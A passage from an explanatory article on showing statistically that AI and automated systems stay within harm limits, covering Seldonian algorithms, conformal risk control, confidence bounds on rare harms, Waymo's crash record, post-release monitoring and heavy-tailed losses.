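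Thomas and colleagues tried the method in a simulation of people with type 1 diabetes, where the program chose how much insulin to inject before meals. A standard algorithm, whose reward included a penalty for low blood sugar, often returned treatments that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements using one to five months of data. In another test, with records of 43,303 Brazilian students, standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% probability.

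Developers can easily undermine the guarantee by testing new candidates until one passes. If 20 candidates all slightly exceed the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Even if every developer follows the rules, the share of released models that are safe can be well below 95%. Suppose 100 developers each test one candidate, and 99 of the candidates are just over the limit. About five of those 99 will pass by luck, so most of the released models will exceed the limit even if the one safe candidate also passes.

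*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) added a Seldonian test to Safe RLHF. To make the candidate model more likely to pass, training replaced the average cost with a pessimistic estimate, the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation. In 30 trials with a small language model, every candidate passed the test and none broke the limit. If the true failure rate had been 10%, the maximum the method allowed, 30 successes would have had a probability of only about 4%, so the result supports the claim that the method stays within that rate.

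They also compared the two methods at five limits, from 0 down to −12, where lower limits are stricter. Safe RLHF's models met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but not −9 or −12, while the new method's models met all five. They ran only one trial per limit, so the results are weak evidence about how often either method fails. When GPT-4 judged 100 pairs of replies for harmlessness, it chose the new method's reply in 46, Safe RLHF's in 29 and neither in 25.

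Chittepu and colleagues assume that average harm scores follow a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples unless rare replies account for most of the harm. They also assume that users will keep sending the same kinds of prompts. That assumption fails when people rephrase dangerous requests to get past a model's refusals.

### Adjusting a finished model

A hospital that buys a model often can't retrain it, but it may be able to change how cautiously the model acts. For the scan reader, the hospital could lower the score at which the model flags a scan. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to choose such a setting from calibration examples with known answers.

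Let $t$ be the setting, with larger values more cautious, and let $\hat{R}(t)$ be the average loss on $n$ calibration examples. If $B$ is the largest possible loss and $d$ the limit, the rule is to choose the least cautious setting for which

$$\frac{n\,\hat{R}(t) + B}{n+1} \le d.$$

The theorem states that the expected loss on the next case is then at most $d$, under these assumptions:

- The calibration examples and the next case are exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change their joint probabilities. Independent draws from the same population satisfy this.
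- The loss on each case never rises as the setting becomes more cautious, and it never exceeds $B$. (There is also a technical condition on how the loss may jump.)
- At the most cautious setting, the loss on every case is at most $d$.

The proof treats the next case as one more example. Because the order of the cases carries no information, the next case is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$ cases, so its expected loss is the average of their losses. Its actual loss is still unknown, so the rule uses the worst possible value, $B$. The chosen setting is therefore at least as cautious as it would be if the loss were known, and by assumption more caution never increases the loss.

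With 1,000 calibration examples, a limit of 0.05 and a maximum loss of 1, the condition is

$$\frac{1000\,\hat{R}(t)+1}{1001} \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad \hat{R}(t) \le 0.04905.$$

The rule is only slightly stricter than requiring an average loss of at most 0.05 on the examples. If the losses are independent, never negative and vary smoothly enough, Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that the expected loss is at least $d - 2B/(n+1)$, or about 0.048 here, which is close to the limit.

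With a maximum loss of 100, no setting can qualify, because the left side would be 100/1001, or about 0.1, even if every calibration example had a loss of zero. That is twice the limit. The hospital would need at least 1,999 examples for a setting to qualify, even with zero loss on all of them. With fewer, the method uses the most cautious setting, which is within the limit only if the third assumption is true. For the scan reader's limit of 12 deaths per million, with a loss of 1 for each death, the minimum is 83,333 scans with known outcomes.

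The scan reader also violates the assumption that greater caution never increases the loss. Flagging more scans prevents deaths from missed cancers but adds deaths from follow-up tests. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when greater caution can increase the loss, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. To fix this, they replace the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one.

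For the scan reader, this means treating every healthy scan as if the model had flagged it. Those scans then account for 9.9 expected deaths per million, leaving 2.1 for missed cancers. The model may miss only 105 of the 10,000 cancers, so it needs a sensitivity of 98.95% instead of the 94.25% calculated earlier. This keeps expected harm within the limit, but the extra sensitivity brings more false alarms. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extend the theory to losses that are not monotone.

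Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the original method on images of gut polyps, with a limit of 10% on the average share of each polyp that the model missed. They divided the images at random 1,000 times, each time using 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for checking. The average result was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of them were over the limit, although part of that scatter comes from having only 781 images to check. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the average over all possible calibration sets rather than the result for any particular one.

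The guarantee weakens quickly when conditions change. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss may then exceed the limit by up to the maximum loss $B$ times a sum over all the calibration examples. Each term in the sum is the total variation distance between the distributions of that example and the next case, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event. If the cancer rate rises from 1% to 2% and nothing else changes, this distance is 0.01. With 1,000 examples and a maximum loss of 1, the bound is the limit plus 10, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway. The actual loss may rise far less, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. If only the mix of inputs has changed and the hospital knows how, it can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to the kinds of examples that have become more common.

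### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | What it guarantees | What the average covers | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained reinforcement learning | The best policy under the constraint has an expected cost of at most $d$; practical training may not find it | Training inputs and the policy's random choices | Unfinished training, a poor cost model, new kinds of input |
| Seldonian algorithm | A probability of at most $\delta$ of returning a model over the limit | New cases for one fixed model; $\delta$ refers to possible data sets | Repeated attempts, an unsuitable confidence bound, changed conditions |
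| Conformal risk control | Expected loss on the next case of at most $d$ | The next case and the calibration examples together | Losses that rise with caution or have no maximum, changed conditions |

Suppose 100 hospitals each calibrate the same model on their own patients. Conformal risk control keeps the average expected harm over many such hospitals within the limit, but close to half of them could end up above it. If each hospital used a Seldonian algorithm with $\delta = 0.05$, about five at most would be expected to install a model over the limit, and some of the others would get no new model. An authority responsible for the national total might accept the conformal guarantee, but a patient who can only use one hospital has good reason to prefer the Seldonian one.

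*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) similarly describes high-probability guarantees as more conservative, and guarantees on an expected value as tighter on average but open to occasional violations. It adds that a Seldonian algorithm certifies only the models it produces and can't regulate a model that someone else has trained. This gives conformal methods an advantage for a hospital that buys its software.

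A developer with full access to the model can train it under a constraint to find a good candidate, then run a Seldonian test on that candidate with data held out from training. For the scan reader, the loss in that test should be expected deaths, calculated with the same fatality rates as in the written requirement. If the test uses a learned cost model's score instead, the guarantee applies only to that score and not to expected deaths.

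## Showing from data that the limit is met

A test of a finished model has to compare the limit with an upper confidence bound on expected harm, because the average harm in a test can be low by luck. Suppose a delivery robot breaks someone's leg with probability 0.02 per year. Its expected harm is 2 lost days per year, twice the limit of 1. A tester who runs it for 50 robot-years has a 36% chance of seeing no broken legs and recording an average harm of zero.

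To find the 95% upper bound, the tester calculates, for each possible value of the true expected harm, the probability of a result at least as good as the one observed. The bound is the largest value for which that probability is at least 5%. This procedure gives a bound below the true value in at most 5% of tests, so a system that exceeds its limit has at most a 5% chance of passing.

### When a test finds no harm

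If each trial causes harm with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of $n$ trials without harm is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 50 robot-years without a broken leg, the upper bound on the yearly probability of one is about 0.06. At 100 lost days per broken leg, the expected harm could be as high as 6 lost days per year, far above the limit. The tester would need about 300 robot-years without a broken leg to show that the robot meets the limit.

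The EU's indicative figure for automated driving, one death per 10 million hours, requires 30 million hours without a death. The 8,000 robotaxis of 2025, each running ten hours a day, would take just over a year to drive them. Every death along the way raises the number of hours needed:

| Deaths so far | Hours needed to show the limit is met | Observed rate as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
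| 0 | 30 million | 0% |
| 1 | 47 million | 21% |
| 3 | 78 million | 39% |
| 10 | 170 million | 59% |

The tester has to fix the number of hours in advance. Suppose a developer plans to stop and claim success after 30 million hours if nobody has died, and otherwise to continue to 47 million hours and claim success if there has been only one death. A system exactly at the limit would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it gets two chances.

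The table also treats deaths as separate events. If one crash can kill four people, the tester should bound the rate of fatal crashes and multiply it by the average number of deaths per crash. A record with no fatal crashes provides no information about that average.

### When harms differ in size

Suppose the losses in a test are independent and each lies between 0 and a known maximum $B$. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the probability that the test average falls below the true average by $\varepsilon$ or more:

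$$\Pr(\text{true average} - \text{test average} \ge \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/B^2}.$$

Setting the right side equal to $\delta$, the accepted chance of error, and solving for $n$ gives the number of examples needed:

$$n = \frac{B^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $B = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the required test size is about 1.5 million examples. An average loss of 0.004 on a test of that size would show, with 95% confidence, that the expected loss is at most 0.005. If a single loss could be as large as 10, the same margin would require 150 million examples, and for a maximum of 100 it would require 15 billion.

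Hoeffding's inequality needs so many examples because it allows for the greatest possible variance, with half the losses at zero and half at the maximum. Losses from rare harms vary much less. If 3,000 trials produce no loss and the maximum loss is 1, Hoeffding's margin is still 0.022, while the 3/n rule gives a bound of 0.001. A third bound, empirical Bernstein, uses the variance observed in the test. For a loss of 1 that occurs once in 1,000 trials, this bound has a margin of 0.001 with about 21,000 examples.

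Conformal risk control needs less data, but it doesn't certify one particular model. Like Hoeffding's inequality, it requires a maximum loss, and some harms have no obvious maximum.

### Testing the scan reader

The scan reader needs a sensitivity of at least 94.25% if its false-alarm rate is 5%. If the developer observes a sensitivity of 95%, the usual approximation for the number of scans with cancer needed to show this is

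$$n = \frac{1.645^2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05}{0.0075^2} \approx 2{,}300,$$

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to one-sided 95% confidence and 0.0075 is the gap between 95% and 94.25%. A stricter version, which uses the scatter expected from a model exactly at the minimum, needs about 2,600. The narrow gap accounts for most of this. A model that missed nothing would need only 51 cancers.

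The developer should plan a larger test, because a model with a true sensitivity of 95% will score below 95% about half the time. A test with about 5,700 cancers would give such a model an 80% chance of passing. At one cancer per 100 scans, that requires 570,000 routine scans, more than half a year of the whole programme.

Adding known cancers from a specialist hospital is much quicker, but those cancers may be larger and easier to see than the ones that screening has to find. The model may also have learned to recognise the hospital's scanner instead of the cancer. The National Academies describe a system that distinguished bears from dogs by the snow in the background. They recommend altering irrelevant parts of test images to expose such shortcuts, and having a separate team collect the test data.

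Even a perfect measurement of sensitivity would not test the assumed 2% death rate among missed cancers. If the model misses 500 cancers per million scans, it meets the limit of 12 expected deaths only if at most 2.3% of those cancers are fatal. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 missed cancers and find 20 deaths, which matches the assumed rate. The 95% upper bound on the rate is then about 2.9%, which gives 15 expected deaths per million scans. To bring the bound down to 2.3%, they would have to follow nearly 6,000 missed cancers, as many as the model misses in 12 years. The authority will probably have to accept the 2% on weaker evidence, and the test report should state this next to the confidence level.

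The mix of patients is also uncertain. For research data sets, the National Academies propose requiring the risk to stay below the tolerated level throughout a range of scenario probabilities. If the share of scans showing a cancer could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, the scan reader would have to meet the limit at 1.5%, which requires a sensitivity of about 96.2%. Testers only have to check the extremes of the range, because expected harm is a weighted average over the scenarios and is therefore always highest at an extreme.

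Testing twenty scenarios separately, each with the same limit on the probability of harm, takes twenty times as many harm-free trials as testing one. Some assumptions can't be tested before release. The National Academies give the example of a detector for unfamiliar objects, whose measured error rate is valid only if the unfamiliar objects in the test are representative of those it will be used on later.

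### The evidence on automated driving

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a U.S. research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the U.S. rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, running day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test driving alone.

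Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, close to the smaller of those figures. But it accumulated them mostly by carrying the public. The company publishes its crash rates beside those of human drivers in the same areas and calculates 95% confidence intervals with an exact Poisson method, which is designed for counts of rare events. Applying that method to the number of crashes implied by its figures gives these results:

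| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles, with 95% interval | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 |

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the same streets. The evidence is also fairly strong for serious injuries and deaths combined, although the count is tiny and leaves out cases for which Waymo had not yet obtained a police report. Three more serious or fatal crashes would double Waymo's rate, but it would still be far below the human rate.

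The results for single cities depend more on mileage. Waymo reports no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. For Los Angeles, with 67.1 million miles, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.045 serious crashes per million miles, against a human rate of 0.15. The bound for Austin is 0.14, just below the human rate of 0.17. The bound for Atlanta, with 8.6 million miles, is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. An average human driver would have a 15% chance of driving 8.6 million miles there without a serious crash.

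None of these figures is an expected harm. Waymo classifies each crash by its worst injury, so a crash that kills three people counts once. The federal reports it relies on don't give the number of people injured at each level of severity.

#### Which human drivers to compare with

Waymo's benchmark covers everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same counties, including drunk and distracted drivers. The company gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most and leaves out freeways, but it lacks the mileage data to adjust for time of day. It would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. If sober, attentive drivers had half the average crash rate, Waymo's rate would still be lower for every outcome in the table.

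The benchmark is partly an estimate, because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police and Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to Waymo.

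Using the wrong unit can reverse a comparison. U.S. police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. The rates were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3. Comparing it with the 1.9 would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it should.

Waymo says that no suitable public data exist for comparing its robotaxis with taxi drivers, who might seem the most natural comparison. Nessen (2026), writing for the New York news site Gothamist, covered a Hunter College report that found more fatal and injury crashes per mile for Waymo than for the city's other for-hire vehicles. The researchers later retracted their analysis, citing discrepancies in the city's crash data. It therefore remains uncertain whether Waymo is safer than professional drivers.

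#### An outside study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a U.S. research body funded by insurers, did its own comparison using data from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 64 driverless crashes serious enough for police reports in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than for human drivers. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

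These results rely on judgement. Researchers had to decide which of 736 crashes, across all companies, a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and they chose 22%. If they had counted twice as many of Waymo's, its advantage would have been about 37% instead of 68%. The evidence for minor crashes is therefore less certain than the large number of crashes suggests. For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, close to Waymo's own figure. (Waymo lists a quotation from an IIHS officer under "Safety Research Partners", so the institute is an outside source but not a hostile one.)

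IIHS criticises the federal reporting system more than the cars, and considers it inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. Raw crash counts are a poor substitute for rates. The Los Angeles Times (2026), in *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*, found that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but the company had also put many more cars on the road.

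#### What the data show about deaths

Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it doesn't publish a separate rate for them. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. If the San Francisco and Arizona crashes are the only fatal ones within the 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound is about 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. That is twice Kalra and Paddock's benchmark, although their benchmark counts deaths on all U.S. roads, including freeways.

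The cars are probably much safer than that bound, given their low rate of serious crashes. But a regulator that limited only deaths could not yet confirm from road data that Waymo meets the limit.

### Simulation, importance sampling and near misses

Developers can try to learn about rare harms without waiting for them to happen. Waymo simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but it can't reveal crashes that only a machine would cause, because the sample contained none. The results also depend on simulated road users and sensors behaving like real ones, and the National Academies warn that performance can change between simulation and reality.

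Importance sampling makes simulation more efficient by generating dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for this. If $p(x)$ is the real probability of a situation $x$ and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulation, the tester multiplies each cost $C(x)$ by $p(x)/q(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[C(x)] = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[C(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van on 1 trip in 100,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in 1% of these cases. A tester who simulated ordinary trips would need about a billion of them to see 100 collisions. A tester who simulated only trips where a pedestrian steps out would need about 10,000. Multiplying the 1% collision rate in those trips by 1/100,000 gives the rate for ordinary trips, which is one collision in 10 million.

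The estimate depends on the 1 in 100,000 figure being right. If pedestrians actually step out on 1 trip in 20,000, the true risk is five times higher, and running more simulations won't correct the error. The tester must also include every situation that could cause harm, because the estimate omits harm from any situation the simulation can't produce.

Near misses, such as hard braking or close passes, are common enough to count within days. If one hard-braking event in 1,000 leads to an injury, 2,000 such events imply two expected injuries. But that ratio can change with the system, since a more cautious car might brake hard more often and hit fewer people.

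Such a ratio can differ substantially between human drivers and an automated system, as it does in Waymo's data. In the human benchmark, about 5.7% of injury crashes involve a serious injury or death. At that rate, about 10 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been serious, but only about 3 were. The prediction was too pessimistic here, but it could be too optimistic for a system with unfamiliar faults. Near misses are better suited to detecting that something has changed than to proving that a limit is met.

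### Monitoring after release

Data collected before a model update describe the older version of the system. Waymo reports crash rates for all its software releases combined, because splitting the miles by release would leave too few for each. It says it assesses each new release separately before deployment, using simulations and other tests.

Waymo's mileage gives a rough idea of how long it would take to collect new road evidence. *From the road* (2026) puts the total at just over 220 million miles by the end of March, so the fleet added about 17 million miles a month up to June. If the whole fleet ran a new release and had no serious crashes, it could show within about a month that the release's rate of serious crashes was below the human benchmark. Showing that the release caused no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would take 16 months without a death, and Waymo would probably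 have updated the software again by then.

Updates to the scan reader are easier to check because the developer can run the old and new versions on the same stored scans. But after repeatedly adjusting the reader and retesting it on those scans, the developer needs new ones.

Conditions can also change while the model stays the same. At a sensitivity of 95%, the scan reader misses about 42 cancers a month. If the authority investigated after any month with more than 60 misses, it would have a false alarm about once in 28 years. If sensitivity fell to 90%, misses would double and the first month would almost certainly trigger an investigation. If it fell only to 94%, expected deaths would rise to about 12.5 per million scans, which is over the limit, but an investigation would take 14 months on average to trigger. A running total would detect a small decline like this sooner. Both methods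 raise the alarm only after the missed cancers have been discovered.

Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether the limit is met. A scan reader with 10.5 expected deaths a year is within the limit of 12, but it will still cause more than 12 deaths in about one year in four. The authority would have to see 19 deaths in a year to be 95% confident that the model was over the limit. If it waits for that much evidence before acting, patients are exposed in the meantime to a model that may be over the limit.

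A requirement should therefore set a lower threshold for precautions, such as having a radiologist read every scan again, than for concluding that the developer has broken the limit. It should also state who makes the decision and what evidence would allow normal use to resume.

In November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles acted on this kind of early evidence when it called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three of the cars had entered a closed construction zone on a freeway, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so the measured harm from them was zero. Waymo's benchmarks exclude freeways, so its record on city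 streets couldn't show how safe the cars were on freeways.

Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company resumed freeway driving in July. The changes evidently hadn't fixed the problem. The department will lift the ban only when Waymo demonstrates effective corrections. This condition is sensible, but it would be easier to check if it specified how many construction zones the cars must handle correctly. By the 3/n rule, 300 representative encounters without an error would show that the error rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence.

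## Checking whether the harms are heavy-tailed

Counting harms was enough for most of these tests because each harm had a fixed size. A wrong reading of a scan can kill at most one patient, although a faulty update that reached every hospital could kill many. With other systems, the damage varies greatly from one incident to the next. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to manage customer accounts. Most of its mistakes cost about €20,000 to fix, but one that exposed every customer's records could cost thousands of times as much. When harms vary this widely, a few rare incidents can account for most of the expected harm, and a test may contain none of them.

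### The Pareto distribution

A distribution has a heavy tail if its extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. If losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of €100,000, about 1 loss in 22,000 exceeds €1 million and only 1 in 485 million exceeds €2 million. The standard example of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, in which

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{\alpha} \quad \text{for } x \ge m.$$

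Here $m$ is the smallest possible loss and $\alpha$ is the tail index. Doubling $x$ divides the probability of a loss exceeding $x$ by $2^\alpha$, however large $x$ is. With a tail index of 1.5 and the same mean of €100,000, about 1 loss in 164 exceeds €1 million and 1 in 465 exceeds €2 million.

To find the mean, multiply each loss by its probability density, $\alpha m^\alpha / x^{\alpha+1}$, and integrate:

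$$\mathbb{E}[X] = \int_m^\infty x\,\frac{\alpha m^\alpha}{x^{\alpha+1}}\,dx = \alpha m^\alpha \int_m^\infty x^{-\alpha}\,dx = \frac{\alpha m}{\alpha-1}.$$

The last step works only if $\alpha$ exceeds 1. Otherwise the integral grows without limit and the mean is infinite. Repeating the calculation with $x^2$ shows that the variance is infinite for any $\alpha$ of 2 or less.

The same integral gives the share of the mean that comes from the worst fraction $q$ of losses. The worst fraction starts at the loss $x_q$ for which $(m/x_q)^\alpha = q$. Integrating from $x_q$ instead of $m$ multiplies the result by $(m/x_q)^{\alpha-1}$, so the share is

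$$\left(\frac{m}{x_q}\right)^{\alpha-1} = q^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha} = q^{\,1-1/\alpha}.$$

| Tail index | Mean, if the smallest loss is 1 | Share from the worst 10% | Share from the worst 1% | Share from the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 22% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 2 | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 46% | 22% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 81% | 66% | 53% |

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) illustrates the difference between thin and heavy tails with weight and wealth. Nobody weighs more than ten average adults, so no single person adds much to the total weight of a crowd. But one person can be richer than the poorest two billion people together. Similarly, total harm comes from many events when the tail is thin, but can come mostly from the largest event when the tail is heavy.

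### Why past averages are usually too low

Suppose the agent's incidents follow a Pareto distribution with a smallest loss of €10,000 and a tail index of 1.1. Half of them cost less than €18,800, but the mean is €110,000. One incident in 1,000 costs more than €5.3 million, and such incidents account for 53% of the mean.

If the agent causes 100 incidents a year, its expected harm is €11 million a year, which exceeds the company's limit of €8 million by more than a third. After ten years the company has a record of 1,000 incidents, and there is a 37% chance that none of them cost more than €5.3 million. If none did, the recorded average is typically around €51,000 per incident, or €5.1 million a year, and the agent appears to be well within the limit.

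The sample average is unbiased, since its average over all possible records is the true mean of €110,000. But it is somewhat too low in most records and far too high in a few. For a tail index $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, the probability that the sample average falls below the true mean approaches $1/\alpha$ as the sample grows. This limit is 67% for a tail index of 1.5 and 91% for 1.1.

The average then jumps when a record loss occurs. If incident number 1,001 costs €60 million, the average rises from €51,000 to €111,000. Each incident has about a 1 in 14,000 chance of being that large or larger. An inspector might conclude that the agent had suddenly become more dangerous, although it had not changed.

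If harms are heavy-tailed, collecting more data improves the estimate of their average slowly. With thin tails, halving the typical error of an average takes 4 times as many incidents. With a tail index of 1.5 it takes 8 times as many, and with 1.1 it takes about 2,000 times as many. The usual confidence bounds don't solve the problem, because the normal approximation requires a finite variance and Hoeffding's inequality requires a known maximum loss.

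### When harm has a maximum

Real losses have a maximum. A pandemic can't kill more people than are alive, and a company can't lose more than it owns. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) points out that any quantity with a maximum has a finite mean, so an infinite mean calculated from such data must be wrong. But the finite mean can depend largely on the assumed maximum.

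Suppose that no incident can cost more than $H$, and count every loss above $H$ as exactly $H$. The mean for the agent becomes

$$m + \int_m^H \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{\alpha} dx = m\left(1 + \frac{1-(m/H)^{\alpha-1}}{\alpha-1}\right).$$

| Tail index | Mean with a maximum of €1 billion | Mean with a maximum of €100 billion | Mean with no maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | €29,900 | €30,000 | €30,000 |
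| 1.1 | €78,400 | €90,000 | €110,000 |
| 0.8 | €460,000 | €1.2 million | Infinite |

At a tail index of 1.5, the maximum harm assumed has little effect on the mean, but at 0.8, raising it from €1 billion to €100 billion multiplies the mean by 2.6. The company can't tell from its records which maximum is right, because at a tail index of 0.8 only 1 incident in 10,000 reaches €1 billion, and there is a 90% chance that a record of 1,000 incidents contains none that large.

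Taleb and Cirillo propose a way to estimate the mean of such bounded losses. If $L$ is the smallest loss, they replace each loss $y$ with

$$z = L - H \ln\!\left(\frac{H-y}{H-L}\right).$$

This barely changes losses far below $H$, but it stretches losses close to $H$ towards infinity. They fit a heavy tail to the stretched losses and then convert the result back to get a finite "shadow mean". The shadow mean still depends on $H$. When the tail index is below 1 and $H$ is large, it grows roughly as $H^{1-\alpha}$, much as in the last row of the table. The method is therefore a consistent way to use a maximum that someone has already supplied.

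*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the same approach to pandemics, where the world population (7.7 billion at the time) is an obvious maximum. Even there, according to the paper, no model can use the data to distinguish a tail with a very distant limit from one with no limit.

Choosing the maximum also requires deciding whose losses count. The company's own loss can't exceed its assets, but its customers can go on losing money after it is bankrupt. Taleb and Cirillo warn that a reinsurer, a firm that insures insurance companies, can lose much more than the maximum payout on one contract, because it can hold many contracts on the same source of risk. A supplier whose agent runs at a thousand companies is in the same position, since one fault could cause the maximum loss at all of them.

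### When the scale is unknown

Lack of knowledge can produce a heavy tail even when the losses themselves have a thin one. Suppose losses from another agent follow an exponential distribution, but the company has seen only three incidents, which cost €100,000 on average. If it treats €100,000 as the true mean, the probability that the next loss exceeds €1 million is about 1 in 22,000.

The true mean could easily be €200,000 or more. To allow for this, a Bayesian analyst averages over all the possible means, weighted by how well each fits the record. Let $n$ be the number of incidents and $S$ their total cost. With a common choice of starting weights that assumes very little, the probability that the next loss exceeds $x$ is

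$$\left(\frac{S}{S+x}\right)^{n}.$$

This is a power law with tail index $n$. After three incidents, the probability of a loss above €1 million is $(300/1300)^3$, or about 1 in 81. After 100 incidents with the same average loss, it would be about 1 in 14,000, which is much closer to the exponential figure. After a single incident, the tail index would be 1 and the expected loss would be infinite, although every exponential distribution in the mixture has a finite mean.

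The economist Martin Weitzman used this effect in his "dismal theorem" about climate change. As *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) presents it, the theorem concerns how much people would give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. An extra unit is worth more to people who have less. With a standard utility function, its value when consumption is $C$ is proportional to $C^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ measures aversion to risk. If $\eta$ is 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much when consumption falls to a tenth of its earlier level, and 10,000 times as much when it falls to a hundredth.

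The amount people would give up today depends on the average of $C^{-\eta}$ over all possible futures. If $\ln C$ follows a normal distribution with a known spread, severe falls in consumption become rare quickly enough to keep that average finite. But if people have to estimate the spread from limited data, $\ln C$ has a power-law tail, like the next loss in the example above. Each tenfold fall in consumption still multiplies the value of an extra unit by 100, but its probability shrinks by a smaller factor each time. The product of the two eventually grows, so the average is infinite. Assuming that consumption can't fall below some minimum makes the average finite again, but its value then depends on that minimum.

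William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the theorem holds only under special conditions, including that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If that value levelled off at, say, 10,000 times today's, the average would be finite. Nordhaus is right that the theorem doesn't make every calculation of expected loss meaningless. But someone still has to decide where the value levels off, without data on how people value consumption when they have almost none.

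A requirement that counts deaths or euros is less affected by this problem, because each death or euro has the same weight however many there are. Any maximum on the total then makes expected harm finite, though the result may still depend heavily on which maximum the analyst chose.

### Four checks on a record of losses

An analyst with a list of losses can apply four checks, starting with the simplest. Each can mislead when the list contains few large losses.

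#### Exceedance plot

For each loss, the analyst plots the share of incidents that were at least that large, using logarithmic scales on both axes. A Pareto distribution gives a straight line, because

$$\ln P(X > x) = \alpha \ln m - \alpha \ln x,$$

and the slope of the line is $-\alpha$. An exponential distribution gives a curve that bends down more and more steeply.

A straight line on the plot is weak evidence of a power law. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a normal distribution, can look nearly straight over a wide range of sizes, even though its mean is always finite. The right-hand end of the plot matters most, but it depends on very few incidents. The largest of 50 losses appears at 2%, but the true probability of a loss that large could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to 6%.

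#### Mean-excess plot

The analyst chooses a threshold $u$, averages how far the losses above it exceed it, and repeats this for higher and higher thresholds. For an exponential distribution, the average excess is the same at every threshold. For a Pareto distribution with $\alpha$ above 1, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[X-u \mid X>u] = \frac{u}{\alpha-1},$$

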